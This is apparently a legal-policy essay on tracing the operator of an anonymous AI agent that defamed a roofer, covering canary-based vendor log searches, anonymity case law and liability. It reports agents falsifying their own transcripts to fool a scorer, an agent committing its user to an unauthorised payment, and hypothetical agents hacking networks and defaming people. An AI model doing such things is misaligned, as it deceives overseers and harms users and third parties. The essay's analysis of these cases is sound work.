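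In both incidents the vendor was also the operator, so it had no customer to identify and no customer's privacy to protect. Marsh's case is harder. A vendor has less reason to look for harm done by one of several million customers than for harm done in its own tests. The Philadelphia police would probably never have learned the truth if Anthropic had not reviewed its records and reported what it found.

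### Searching for text that already exists

Marsh does have the text of the post, which a vendor could search for. If harborwatch's software published the model's output unchanged, the same sentences should appear in one vendor's logs with a time and a customer account.

Investigators have already identified someone in roughly this way. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, which Pfefferkorn examines in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several websites that shared child sexual abuse material. The administrator described using ChatGPT and repeated specific prompts and some of the responses. The government used that text to obtain a warrant for the names, addresses and payment data on the matching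 account, along with the user's other conversations. OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited, because it covered only an account that had both entered a particular prompt and received particular long responses, but she worries about future warrants. Police have used "reverse warrants" to ask Google for everyone who searched for a given phrase. A reverse warrant for a street address might identify an arsonist, but it would also identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver who looked up the address. A "reverse prompt warrant" could similarly identify uninvolved people from their chat logs.

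The method is less promising for a civil plaintiff. Only the government can get a warrant, and it has to show probable cause. OpenAI's policy for law enforcement also requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, and Pfefferkorn asks how well, and how far back, the company can search for a prompt when the request names no account. If a vendor can run such a search, Marsh's request would be narrow, because a 200-word accusation about a named roofer, sent within a few minutes of a known time, is unlikely to appear in two unrelated customers' logs. The search would fail if the agent's software had rewritten the text before posting it, or if the logs no longer existed.

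### Planting a canary

Chocron and colleagues' protocol uses content planted in what the agent reads, called a canary, instead of working on what the agent writes. Suppose the forum's abuse team agrees to help Marsh, and harborwatch is still arguing with her customers.

1. The team plants the canary. It replies to harborwatch under the accusation and mentions "job sheet RM-83K2V", a reference number it has just invented.
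2. It notes when the agent read the reply. Harborwatch answers at 8:14 p.m., two minutes after the reply appeared. The team allows some extra time on either side, since clocks differ and requests can wait in a queue.
3. It sends the reference number and the time window to each participating vendor. Every vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. No unrelated customer's text leaves the vendor.
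4. The vendor reviews the matches. It can warn the customer, slow down or suspend the account, or return the result for use in a legal process.

The short window makes the search feasible because it only has to cover sessions active at that moment, not the whole archive. Marsh also doesn't have to guess which vendor was involved, since the team can ask all of them.

Harborwatch is easy to reach because it answers replies. For an agent that accepts no messages, the team would have to predict which page or account it will visit next and leave the canary there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

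A vendor finds a reference number by searching for its exact characters. Ordinary processing can change or remove it even when nobody is hiding anything. A phone agent may mishear the number, and an agent nearing its context limit may replace earlier messages with a short summary that omits it.

The alternative is to plant properties of meaning, such as an angry tone, a particular subject or a habit of telling anecdotes, which survive summarising and rewording much better. Each property is common on its own, so the authority secretly picks several at random, perhaps five from a list of thirty, and includes them all in text the agent will read. The vendor then runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise each property, and reports a match when a session has at least a set number of the five.

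Both kinds of canary identify whoever is running the account when the canary is used. If Marsh's customer notices the post in March and the forum plants its canary in May, the match shows which vendor account harborwatch was using in May. The operator may have changed vendors in between, or taken over harborwatch from someone else. Marsh would still need the older log, or the operator's own records, to connect the vendor's customer to the original accusation.

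### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues first tested searches for exact strings. These recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in the websites that their hacking agent attacked. Web pages were less reliable, because agents often strip or condense a page before the model receives it. Even when another model condensed the page, each of the eight best kinds of visible string reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

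For properties of meaning, the team used different material in each setting. The results below are for five planted properties, of which the vendor's search had to find at least three in a conversation and at least four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked material | Unmarked material | Recovered | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pages from a public crawl of the web, with properties written in | About 200,000 pages from the same crawl | 96.9% | 10.6% |
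| Conversations | Computer-generated chats of twelve turns, with one message rewritten for each property | About 180,000 such chats | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | Attempts at fifteen practice break-ins on rewritten web pages | 150 attempts on the original pages | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery rates are similar, but the false matches differ by a factor of seven. On web pages, requiring all five properties reduced false matches to 2.0% and recovery to 86.3%. Deliberate evasion also lowers recovery, but it makes the agent worse at its own task.

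These numbers are best treated as provisional. The conversations came from one small model, and real traffic at a vendor would include contracts, code and homework in many languages. The hacking setting had only 150 unmarked attempts, so one more false match would raise the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to search. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test material of equal length.

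### Two hundred innocent sessions

Even a false-match rate below 1% produces many false matches when applied to a large vendor's traffic. In conversations, the strictest setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight plants nine properties and requires six of them for a match. It recovers 79% of marked sessions and falsely matches 0.2% of the others.

Suppose that 100,000 sessions were active when harborwatch read the reply, and one of them was harborwatch's. On average, the search would match 0.2% of the rest, or about 200 unrelated sessions. It would also have a 21% chance of missing harborwatch's session. Any particular match would therefore have about a 0.4% chance of being the right one.

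The forum could plant a second, newly drawn set of properties an hour later and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two rounds are independent, the expected number of innocent matches falls to 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.4, and the chance of catching harborwatch falls to 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%.

| Test | Rounds | Chance of catching the right session | Innocent sessions expected |
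|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (79% and 0.2%) | 1 | 79% | 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 62% | 0.4 |
| Looser (96.4% and 1.5%) | 1 | 96% | 1,500 |
| Looser | 2 | 93% | 23 |
| Looser | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, three rounds of the looser test are better than two of the strict one because they leave slightly fewer innocent sessions and catch harborwatch far more often. However, they require the agent to keep talking.

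With an expected 0.4 innocent sessions left after two strict rounds, the match can still be wrong. If exactly one session remains, it could be harborwatch's, or the rounds could have missed harborwatch's session and left an innocent one. The chance that the remaining session is harborwatch's is about 81%, so roughly one such result in five would point to the wrong customer. That assumes the forum asked the right vendor. If it searched three vendors of the same size, two strict rounds would leave 1.2 innocent sessions on average.

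This reasoning also relies heavily on the assumption of independence, which the main experiments don't test because they search only once. A long session that covers many subjects is more likely than a short one to match any set of properties, so the same customers may keep matching by chance. Large accounts are a bigger problem. A company with 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions would have about ten false matches in each round. If the vendor compares accounts between rounds, that company will almost certainly appear both times. Comparing individual sessions avoids this but may also miss harborwatch, because an agent can start a new session for each task.

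This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to exact strings, since nobody else is likely to type "RM-83K2V" by chance. But other people may read the string where it was posted. The forum is public, and a neighbour might ask an AI assistant to summarise the row about the roofer in the same few minutes, which would put the reference number in the neighbour's session too. It would be better to send the number to harborwatch in a private message, and planting a second number late at night would help to exclude casual readers.

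### What a match can justify

After one round of the strict test, a court would have good reason to order the vendor to preserve the 200 or so matching sessions for a few weeks. But that result couldn't justify giving Marsh the names of 200 customers or suspending them, since at least 199 have done nothing to her.

A single match remaining after two rounds is harder to judge. An 81% chance that it is correct would probably satisfy a court that requires only evidence supporting a reasonable inference. But there is a 19% chance that disclosure would expose a customer with no connection to the forum, and the court could not undo that. It is better to use the match to find the log, then read the log itself. If the session contains harborwatch's username and the accusation against Marsh, the error rate of the search no longer matters much. If it contains only unrelated material, such as tax questions,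 the vendor should disclose nothing.

The vendor's staff could make this check without showing Marsh anyone's conversations. They may have to withhold them, because the law that keeps harborwatch's private messages from her might also treat session logs as the contents of communications, if it covers model vendors. The first stage would then have to rest on the vendor's sworn statement that it searched for this string in this window, found one session, and confirmed that the session produced the post. The vendor would notify its customer before releasing the name, and the customer could object. An exact string and a confirmed post seem to be stronger evidence than an IP address, which cannot show who in a household was typing.

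The log shows only what the model received and returned, and the agent's software may have done something else. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. Those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Still, before accepting the log as an account of what harborwatch did, a court should compare it with the forum's own record.

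A log can also be hard to read because of its length. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and they were so long that METR's investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Harborwatch's log would be shorter, but an operator with forty accounts might have months of sessions, and a small business could not pay an expert to go through them all. Searching the log for Marsh's name first would greatly reduce the work.

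### When the logs are gone

A vendor can run an exact-string search only on text it has stored. To search by meaning, it needs either the text or a temporary copy of the model's internal activity, which it would have to save long enough to search. A vendor that stores neither for a customer has nothing to match to the agent's actions.

The retention period affects the two kinds of search differently. In the timeline for Marsh's case, the judge first allows a subpoena 45 days after the post. If the vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, a search for the text of the accusation would come two weeks too late. A canary could still work, because the forum could plant one on day 46 and harborwatch's next reply would create a new log entry within minutes. Marsh would lose the evidence of how the agent made its mistake, but she could learn which customer to ask about it. Neither method would work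 for an agent that stopped posting on day 10.

Longer retention would make agents easier to trace, but it would also keep more of everyone else's conversations on file. Pfefferkorn notes that once a company stores data it can read, requests for that data follow. Government requests to OpenAI for user data doubled within 2024, to 71 in the second half of the year, and she expects many more. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many reverse warrants, and she asks whether OpenAI could make itself similarly unable to comply. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so keeping every session for a year in case an agent defames someone would sacrifice too much privacy. An order to preserve one session, or one hour of sessions, would expose much less.

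### Agents that the search cannot reach

The protocol covers only models that a vendor runs. If harborwatch's operator ran a model on hardware at home, no outside company would have a session log. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their proposal because, they argue, most capable agents use a vendor, which is cheaper and gives access to the best models. As evidence that even criminals use vendors, they cite an espionage campaign against about thirty targets that ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, and a lone attacker who used two companies' models against Mexican government bodies. These examples may overstate how often criminals use vendors, since a vendor can report misuse of its own models but can't see misuse of models run elsewhere.

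An agent can also use several vendors at once. A cheap model might read the forum and pick out replies worth answering, while a better model from another company writes the answers. The canary would appear in the first company's logs and the accusation in the second's. The forum would still find the customer, but the vendor that matched the canary couldn't confirm that its customer's agent had written the post.

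The customer may not be the operator, either. Many businesses buy access to a model and sell an agent service built on it. If a match led Marsh to one of these businesses, she would then need its records to identify the operator, just as she would if a subpoena to a host led her to a reseller.

### Who may ask for a search

Marsh could not run a search herself, because Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from an authority, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation acting for victims. The vendor would check who was asking, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. These rules keep out stalkers and nuisance requests, but they also leave Marsh dependent on the forum, which gains little from helping her and may have only one part-time moderator.

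The protocol also has the vendor keep the request secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense during the search, because an operator who heard about it could switch the agent off. It becomes hard to defend once there is a match and someone wants the customer's name, because an anonymous speaker would normally get notice and a chance to object at that stage. The vendor could keep the search secret and still tell the customer before disclosing anything.

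Judges will have to decide how many vendors a plaintiff may ask. *Seescandy.com* weighs against a broad search of every vendor's customer records, but asking every vendor to look for one invented reference number in one ten-minute window is a much smaller request, and all but one of them should find nothing. A search for properties of meaning is harder to justify because every large vendor would return its own batch of innocent sessions, including vendors that harborwatch never used.

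The government could use the same technique against readers. An agency could plant a reference number on a website that tracks immigration raids and ask vendors whose sessions contained it. The answer would include the site's own agents, if it had any, and everyone whose assistant had summarised the page that hour, even though those readers had published nothing. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review requests through their abuse teams or a legal process, but an abuse team is in a weak position to refuse a federal agency. A judge should approve the canary before anyone plants it, and should ask where it will go and who else is likely to read it.

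## Whether anyone behind an agent account has a right to anonymity

Suppose a company knows who runs harborwatch, and the operator's lawyer asks the court to withhold the name. Courts that require evidence before disclosure do so to protect anonymous speakers. Helen Marsh's lawyer could argue that software wrote the post, so there is no speaker to protect and the judge should apply the easier standard for ordinary discovery. The nearest precedent involves a website whose operator may have had no First Amendment rights for a different reason, which is that the operator was a foreigner abroad.

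### *Gliner* and the missing rights-holder

An online article accused Gregory Gliner, a British and American citizen living in London, of embezzlement and theft. His wife is the daughter of a Russian businessman who died in 2021, and Gliner believed the article was part of a campaign against the family in a fight over the inheritance. The byline was "Edward Swensson", which Gliner's American lawyer concluded was a pseudonym or the name of someone outside the United States. The trial judge refused to let Gliner subpoena Dynadot, the company that had registered the site's address. In a one-paragraph order, he wrote that Gliner had not explained why disclosure was justified in light of the First Amendment interests of the site's operator and the author.

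The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in *In re Ex Parte Application of Gliner* (2025). Judge Bea explained that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that nothing in the record suggested that the operator or the author was an American or was in the United States. The trial judge had assumed a right existed without any showing that anyone held it, which was an abuse of discretion.

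The court also considered readers, because the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive ideas from abroad. Gliner's subpoena could affect readers indirectly, since an author who loses his anonymity might take the article down. The court thought this possible but found no evidence that the site had any American readers. The site was mostly in English and people in the United States could open it, but the court did not think this was enough.

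The ruling does not guarantee Gliner the names. If the trial judge issues the subpoenas, he must order Dynadot to notify the people affected, or at least try to, and must let them and Dynadot file motions to quash. Bea also listed limits a judge could add, such as showing the names only to Gliner's lawyers, letting him use them in the British case only if he first gets that court's permission to seal them, or barring their use in any other case. The court accepted a permissive first step because it was confident that speakers could get First Amendment protection later. For an agent account, that later protection depends on the notice reaching a human.

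Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day*, a blog post on the ruling, goes further, questioning whether American speech policy should generally block evidence for foreign defamation suits. US courts refuse to recognise foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech, but the United States does not think Britain is wrong to have a different law. That seems right for a British dispute between British residents, but it is less convincing when nobody knows where the author lives.

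### The Kim applications

Two unrelated applicants named Kim asked federal judges in northern California for the names of the people behind YouTube accounts, and the judges ruled on both requests in December 2024. The first applicant, Ms Kim, lives in South Korea with the chairman of one of its largest companies, whose divorce has been national news. Ten anonymous channels had published more than 100 videos about her, some claiming that she had invented her academic credentials. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Interesting Illustration of International Subpoenas Aimed at Identifying Alleged Online Defamers*, the judge inferred that the posters were Korean citizens because the videos had Korean titles and narration and used colloquial Korean. The judge found no First Amendment obstacle to the subpoena and considered it narrow enough.

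Ho Chan Kim, a pastor in South Korea, sued over a video that he said falsely accused him of molesting a church member, drinking alcohol and committing fraud. Google's records showed that from 25 January 2024 the poster had connected only from US IP addresses, and the poster claimed to be a legal resident. The judge in *In re Application of Kim* (Northern District of California, 2024) agreed that an IP address does not prove citizenship, but noted that the pastor had offered no contrary evidence. The judge therefore applied a test much like *Dendrite*'s. The pastor failed it because the video did not identify him and he could only speculate that it was about him.

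Pastor Kim appealed, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have published a ruling as of early December 2026. Hidalgo and Cagle (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California*, support Google and urge the court to apply the same test to every foreign request for an anonymous speaker's name, even when nobody can show where the speaker is.

If a court treats an unknown speaker as a foreigner, an American plaintiff can avoid the American test for identifying anonymous speakers by announcing a foreign lawsuit. The main example is Fredric Eshelman, a wealthy American who said he planned to sue an online critic abroad. A judge first granted his request for a subpoena to Google to identify the critic, who turned out to be American too. Eshelman withdrew the subpoena after Google and the critic challenged it. The ACLU of Northern California, which represented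 the critic, calls the request retaliation.

In a newer Ninth Circuit case, three South Korean men who narrate summaries of Japanese cartoons on YouTube are fighting a copyright subpoena from the publisher KADOKAWA. They signed their own court papers, so their names are public, but the subpoena also seeks their addresses, phone numbers, billing details and IP logs. They argue that the trial judge gave only one sentence to weighing KADOKAWA's need against their right to speak anonymously. Van der Sar reports in *Ninth Circuit Temporarily Halts Order to Unmask Anime Recap YouTubers* that on 4 December 2026, two appeals judges put the disclosure on hold while the court considers a longer pause. The order does not decide whether the men have a right to anonymity. *Gliner* suggests that they have no such right if they are foreign citizens living abroad.

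The evidence in both Kim cases would be much weaker if an agent ran the account. A login address in Virginia shows where a host keeps a server, which someone in Seoul can rent in minutes. An American can also rent a server in Germany and appear foreign. Language is no more reliable, since an agent can write colloquial Korean for an operator who doesn't speak it. The host's billing record is better evidence of where the operator lives, but a company that releases it has usually released the operator's name too.

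### Whether AI output counts as speech

*Gliner* asks whether a person with rights is behind the account. An agent adds the question of whether its output is speech at all. The best-known ruling on this, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), came in a lawsuit by the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway disagreed, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind most chatbots and agents.)

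Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she was not prepared to call it speech "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to MTSU, a university that runs a First Amendment reference site. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so the order remains one trial judge's provisional view.

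Later rulings on personalised feeds are indirectly relevant, because a feed arranges other people's posts rather than writing its own. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of a California law restricting such feeds for minors. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, says the court read the Supreme Court as having left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) rejected a further attempt by TikTok, Meta and YouTube to stop the law being enforced against them. The companies are appealing, according to AEI, a think tank that criticises the decision. A plaintiff could cite these rulings to argue that a computer's choices are not automatically its owner's speech.

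Most scholars in this debate favour protection. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights. They argue that the output may still be protected through the rights of the program's creators and, more importantly, of its users, who have rights to listen and to speak. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, similarly argue that the creator of a bot, an automated account that starts conversations with the public, keeps First Amendment protection even without knowing what the bot will post next.

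Salib (2024) takes the opposite position and warns that treating AI output as protected speech could have dire consequences for AI safety laws. The disagreement is still open, judging by the introduction to Evelyn Mary Aswad's 2026 article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*.

Even if courts adopt the broad view, harborwatch has no right to defame Marsh. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, says that AI output is likely protected but that the usual exceptions, including defamation, still apply. The dispute affects how much evidence Marsh needs before she can learn who is behind the account.

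The "user" in these arguments is usually the person typing to a chatbot. For an agent account, that person is the operator, and the forum's members are third parties who read the agent's posts. They may have a right to keep reading harborwatch's warnings, but that does not entitle them to keep its operator's name secret. As in *Gliner*, disclosure would affect them only if it led the operator to switch the agent off. Readers' rights are therefore a stronger objection to suspending the account than to naming its operator. The operator's own claim to anonymity depends largely on what he contributed to the post.

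### When the operator wrote the message

If the operator wrote the accusation against Marsh and the agent only logged in and posted it, the operator's claim to anonymity is as strong as the former employee's. Like Margaret McIntyre, he is an author who chose to withhold his name. A speaker in a discussion published by FIRE compares the machine to a printing press, where the freedom belongs to the person who operates it.

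The argument against letting him stay anonymous is that an agent lets him act on a larger scale than McIntyre, who handed out leaflets at a school. He could have the agent post his accusation from forty accounts and make it look like the opinion of forty neighbours. Readers have a real interest in knowing that one person is responsible. But McIntyre kept her right to anonymity even though she signed some of her leaflets as if a group had written them. A judge could consider the deception when deciding on disclosure, and could order the forum to reveal that the forty accounts have a common operator without identifying him.

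### When the operator chose only the topic

In the story as told so far, the operator told the agent to warn people about businesses that cheat, and the agent picked Marsh and wrote the post. Lamo and Calo's argument supports the operator, since they see a program as a medium its author communicates through, and nothing in First Amendment law requires speech to be original. A newspaper owner who tells reporters to investigate builders does not lose the paper's protection by leaving the wording to them.

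The reporters have speech rights of their own and the agent has none, which weakens the comparison. If the agent made every important choice, readers also learn little about the operator's opinion of Marsh from his name, because he never formed one. Lamo and Calo describe a limit proposed by the scholar Stuart Benjamin, who would withdraw protection once a machine acts so independently that its creators cannot be said to direct the substance of its message. Operators who give their agents one line of instructions may be close to that limit.

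The danger of retaliation, though, depends mostly on the topic. If someone tells an agent to collect and publish complaints about immigration raids, identifying that person reveals their politics even if the agent chose every word. The operator should therefore have a right to anonymity here too. The judge could give that right less weight when the post at issue is an accusation that the operator neither chose nor read.

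### When the operator never knew of the message

Now suppose he asked the agent to get quotes for repairing his roof, and while comparing roofers it decided that Marsh was a cheat and posted a warning. He had no message to send, so it is hard to see what decision *McIntyre* would protect. Benjamin's limit would probably exclude this post as well.

The operator can still make some arguments for anonymity. If he also uses the account to criticise the town council, identifying him would end his anonymity as its critic too. People might also hesitate to use agents for lawful speech if one unexpected post could link them to everything else they had published. And if he reads the warning later, agrees with it and leaves it up, he comes close to making it his own. The first argument seems the strongest, but it concerns the other posts. If the account has none, he has no right to speak anonymously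 through this post, only an ordinary interest in privacy, which a court can safeguard with a protective order.

To claim the post as his speech, the operator has to accept some connection to it, which may help Marsh prove fault later. But if he says he knew nothing about it, he weakens his claim to anonymity. A judge should let him explain his role through a lawyer and not let Marsh use that explanation as an admission. Otherwise, operators with good claims may be afraid to make them.

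Marsh's printout looks the same in all three cases, and at the start neither she nor the judge has the instructions or session logs that would tell them apart. A rule that fully protects operators in the first case but not at all in the third would therefore need a starting assumption about which case is before the court.

### "This is an AI" and "this is whose AI"

A law could require harborwatch to carry a label saying that software runs it, which is a much smaller demand than requiring the operator's name. With the label, readers would know how to treat the post and the operator would stay anonymous, but Marsh would have nobody to sue. Requiring operators to give their names would provide her with a defendant, but the rule would also apply to every harmless operator.

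Even a label raises a First Amendment question, because the government is making someone say something. Lamo and Calo explain that courts are most tolerant of disclosure requirements in commerce, where a factual disclosure need only be reasonably related to preventing deception. They are warier of labels for art, satire and politics, where doubt about who is speaking may be part of the point. California's 2018 law, which took effect in 2019, covers only bots that mislead people to sell something or influence an election.

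MLRC's *Digital Review* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court lifted an order blocking a Kentucky law that requires registered sex offenders to use their legal names on social media. The court found that the challenger had not done the detailed analysis needed to strike down the whole law, which falls short of upholding it.

Enforcing a requirement to label bots can force a human to reveal their identity. Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician suspects it is an unlabelled bot and complains to a prosecutor, who has to pursue whoever is behind the account to find out. If a person wrote the posts, they have to come forward to prove it, and there is no official way to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

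The same thing could happen to Marsh's former employee. Suppose he has also criticised a builder, accurately, and often posts at three in the morning. To unmask him through a defamation suit, the builder would need evidence that the posts were false. If the builder reports him as an unlabelled bot instead, the truth of the posts doesn't matter, and he loses his anonymity in showing that he obeyed the law. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article that favours AI labels, cites EFF's 2018 objection that California's bill would unmask people who create bots, but the danger seems greater for people who have no bot at all.

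In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought that a person accused of being a bot could usually disprove it by holding a conversation, because bots were bad at it. They expected that to change, and it has. Their other suggestions are still useful. The law could penalise people who make false reports to silence someone, and a platform or trusted third party could confirm that a person runs the account without naming them. Prosecutors don't currently have to accept such a confirmation. Lamo and Calo argue that the government must provide a way to prove compliance without giving up anonymity, so a labelling law should make the confirmation binding unless there is specific evidence that it is false.

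### Who should have to prove that a person is speaking

Judges in northern California have disagreed with Google about this in foreign cases. In one, Google argued that an applicant should have to prove that the anonymous poster is a foreigner. The judge rejected this and did not apply the speech test, because nothing showed that the poster was American. In Pastor Kim's case, modest evidence from Google was enough to bring in the First Amendment, and the pastor lost the point because he did not rebut it.

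Agents make the choice more important, because some people use them to protect themselves. For example, a woman who has fled an authoritarian state and lives in Ohio might write criticism of its government and have an agent reword and post it, so that officials can't recognise her style or guess her time zone from her posting hours. An official could then announce a defamation suit in that country and ask an American court for her name.

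If the person behind an agent account has to prove that the speaker is a person with First Amendment rights, she needs to hear of the request in time, hire a lawyer and disclose facts about herself, such as her immigration status or when she arrived in the country. Each fact makes her easier to identify. Her precautions also make the proof harder. Hidalgo and Cagle note that VPNs hide the kind of location evidence that helped the poster in Pastor Kim's case, and the agent hides the signs of a human author.

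If the official has to prove that nobody with such rights is speaking, the critic doesn't have to say anything about herself. He will rarely be able to prove it, so he will have to offer evidence that her criticism is false, as Marsh would. But he may ask for login records or billing countries to meet his burden, and learn roughly where she is. A court that gives him the burden should therefore not let him meet it through discovery about her.

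Hidalgo and Cagle's proposal would make location irrelevant. It would be the safest rule for dissidents, including those still living under the government they criticise, to whom *Gliner* gives no First Amendment rights. But a Portuguese roofer defamed by a Portuguese operator's agent would then have to satisfy an American speech test because the forum was in California. The same test would protect a foreign disinformation site, which is what Gliner believed PoliticalLore.com to be.

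The person who wants the name should bear the burden. When an account has published opinions or accusations, a court should presume that a person with a right to anonymity is behind it, and proof that software chose the words should not be enough to rebut that presumption. The plaintiff could rebut it with evidence already in hand, as Ms Kim did, or with the operator's own statement that the post had nothing to do with him. The presumption would not apply to an account that only broke into a database.

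The presumption does little harm to Marsh's case. It determines which test she must meet, and she could probably meet the harder one with a sworn statement and her job records. An operator who never knew of the post would sometimes get more protection than he deserves, but only against plaintiffs who have no evidence.

Under *Gliner*, a Ninth Circuit judge probably could not use the presumption to reject a foreign request at the outset, when the record contains nothing about the speaker. The judge would have to apply it after notice, when someone moves to quash. The company may need to file that motion. In Pastor Kim's case, the poster filed a motion long after the 30-day deadline and missed the hearing, and the judge denied the motion. The poster stayed anonymous because Google had filed its own motion.

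The presumption would not protect a dissident who is clearly a foreign citizen living abroad. A judge can still refuse a foreign request as unduly intrusive, and a real danger of imprisonment or violence should be a strong reason to do so. Disclosing the dissident's name only to the applicant's lawyers would be poor protection if the government she criticises can pressure them.

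## Which person or company should answer for the agent

Suppose Helen Marsh wins her motion and the model vendor names the customer whose session produced the accusation. If harborwatch were her former employee, she would now know who wrote the post.

A Doe subpoena assumes that the person it identifies is the person who acted. Courts know that this assumption can fail. In *Cobbler Nevada*, the subscriber ran a care home with a shared connection, but some person still did the copying. With an agent, perhaps no person chose Marsh as the subject, wrote the post or decided to publish it. After Marsh learns the customer's name, she still has to show that the customer controlled the agent when it posted, that he did something wrongful, such as giving it a careless instruction, and that this caused the post, which may instead have resulted from someone else's mistake.

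### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, the person it acts for. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another by sorting many copies and helpers into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

Their main example is set in 2030. A phone app running Anthropic's Claude offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some to measure the network and others to consult a service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points, while Alexa, which runs the household's devices, coordinates with the rest. Alexa soon reports that a 60% improvement is possible, and the owner declines to look at the details.

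Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. One or more AIs had entered default passwords, and the home network has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents, which had consulted an outside network-mapping service called MeshBoost, no longer exist. An agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

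The FBI found the household easily, yet the owner knew almost nothing about what had happened. In a variation of this case, the real wrongdoer is a stranger who got GPT-7 to build a network of hijacked home routers, and the household's Claude fell into a trap set by the stranger's agents. The household's name is then only a lead, and thin identification has to reach the stranger.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. They compare it to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's killing spree but could not touch the employee. Even careful operators cannot predict or watch everything an agent does, so the law should also be able to penalise the agent, for example by taking assets it needs. (They propose algorithmic corporations, companies that AIs run and identifiable people own, partly for this purpose.)

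The proposal depends on agents behaving better when they have something to lose, and harborwatch owns nothing. Marsh wants a correction and money, which a person or company must supply, so her case mainly needs thin identity. But she also needs to tell one session from another, because only the session that produced the accusation contains the instructions and web pages behind it.

### The operator and the end user

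The operator is the obvious first candidate. The vendor's customer file gives his name, and the session log contains his instructions. His own software may have recorded whether he saw drafts, approved posts or ignored complaints.

Marsh's most direct claim against him is negligence. She would have to show that he owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the post, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, and that she suffered a loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, identifies foreseeability as the difficulty, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt.

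A court can reduce the difficulty by describing the risk more generally. The operator told his agent to warn people about businesses that cheat, and accusing the wrong business is the most obvious way for that to go wrong, even if he could not have predicted that the agent would confuse Marsh with a particular other roofer. He could easily have guarded against this by approving each post himself. If he had asked only for roofing quotes, a public accusation would have been much harder to foresee.

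Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers another way to assign responsibility. An employer is normally liable for what an employee does as part of the job, but not for a "frolic", when the employee goes off on private business. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the session log to find the point at which an agent left the job its user gave it. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a talk or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised it to seek access to the event but not to commit him to that payment.

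Under this approach, the warning about Marsh falls within the agent's job if the operator asked for warnings, and probably outside it if he asked for quotes. The comparison with employees is incomplete because Marsh cannot sue the software, as the victim of an employee's frolic could sue the employee. For agents that drift from their task, Yao therefore also turns to strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

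The operator may not be the person who made the request. Suppose a home-repair company runs harborwatch as a service, and a homeowner asks the agent to find a reliable roofer. The company is the operator because it controls the agent's accounts and standing instructions. The homeowner is an end user, and only the company's records would identify her. A negligence claim against her would be weak unless she had asked for the accusation or spread it without checking.

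### The companies that made the agent

In an example from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a startup builds a sales agent on another company's model and sells it to a struggling business. The business's managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it defames competitors in a small fraction of tens of thousands of conversations. The managers gave the instruction, but the startup built the agent and a third company supplied the model.

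The developer of the agent software decides what an operator can see and which actions need approval. The software's default settings, built-in instructions and test results would be evidence against the developer if, for example, the software published posts without offering a way to review them. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot escape liability by blaming the user for failing to step in if it designed the software to start sub-agents the user cannot observe. Harborwatch's operator could make the same argument if a hidden sub-agent wrote the post.

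The model vendor is a candidate if the model introduced the error. If the pages that harborwatch read clearly described two different roofers and the model merged them, the session log would be evidence against the vendor. The vendor's own tests and similar complaints from other customers would strengthen the claim.

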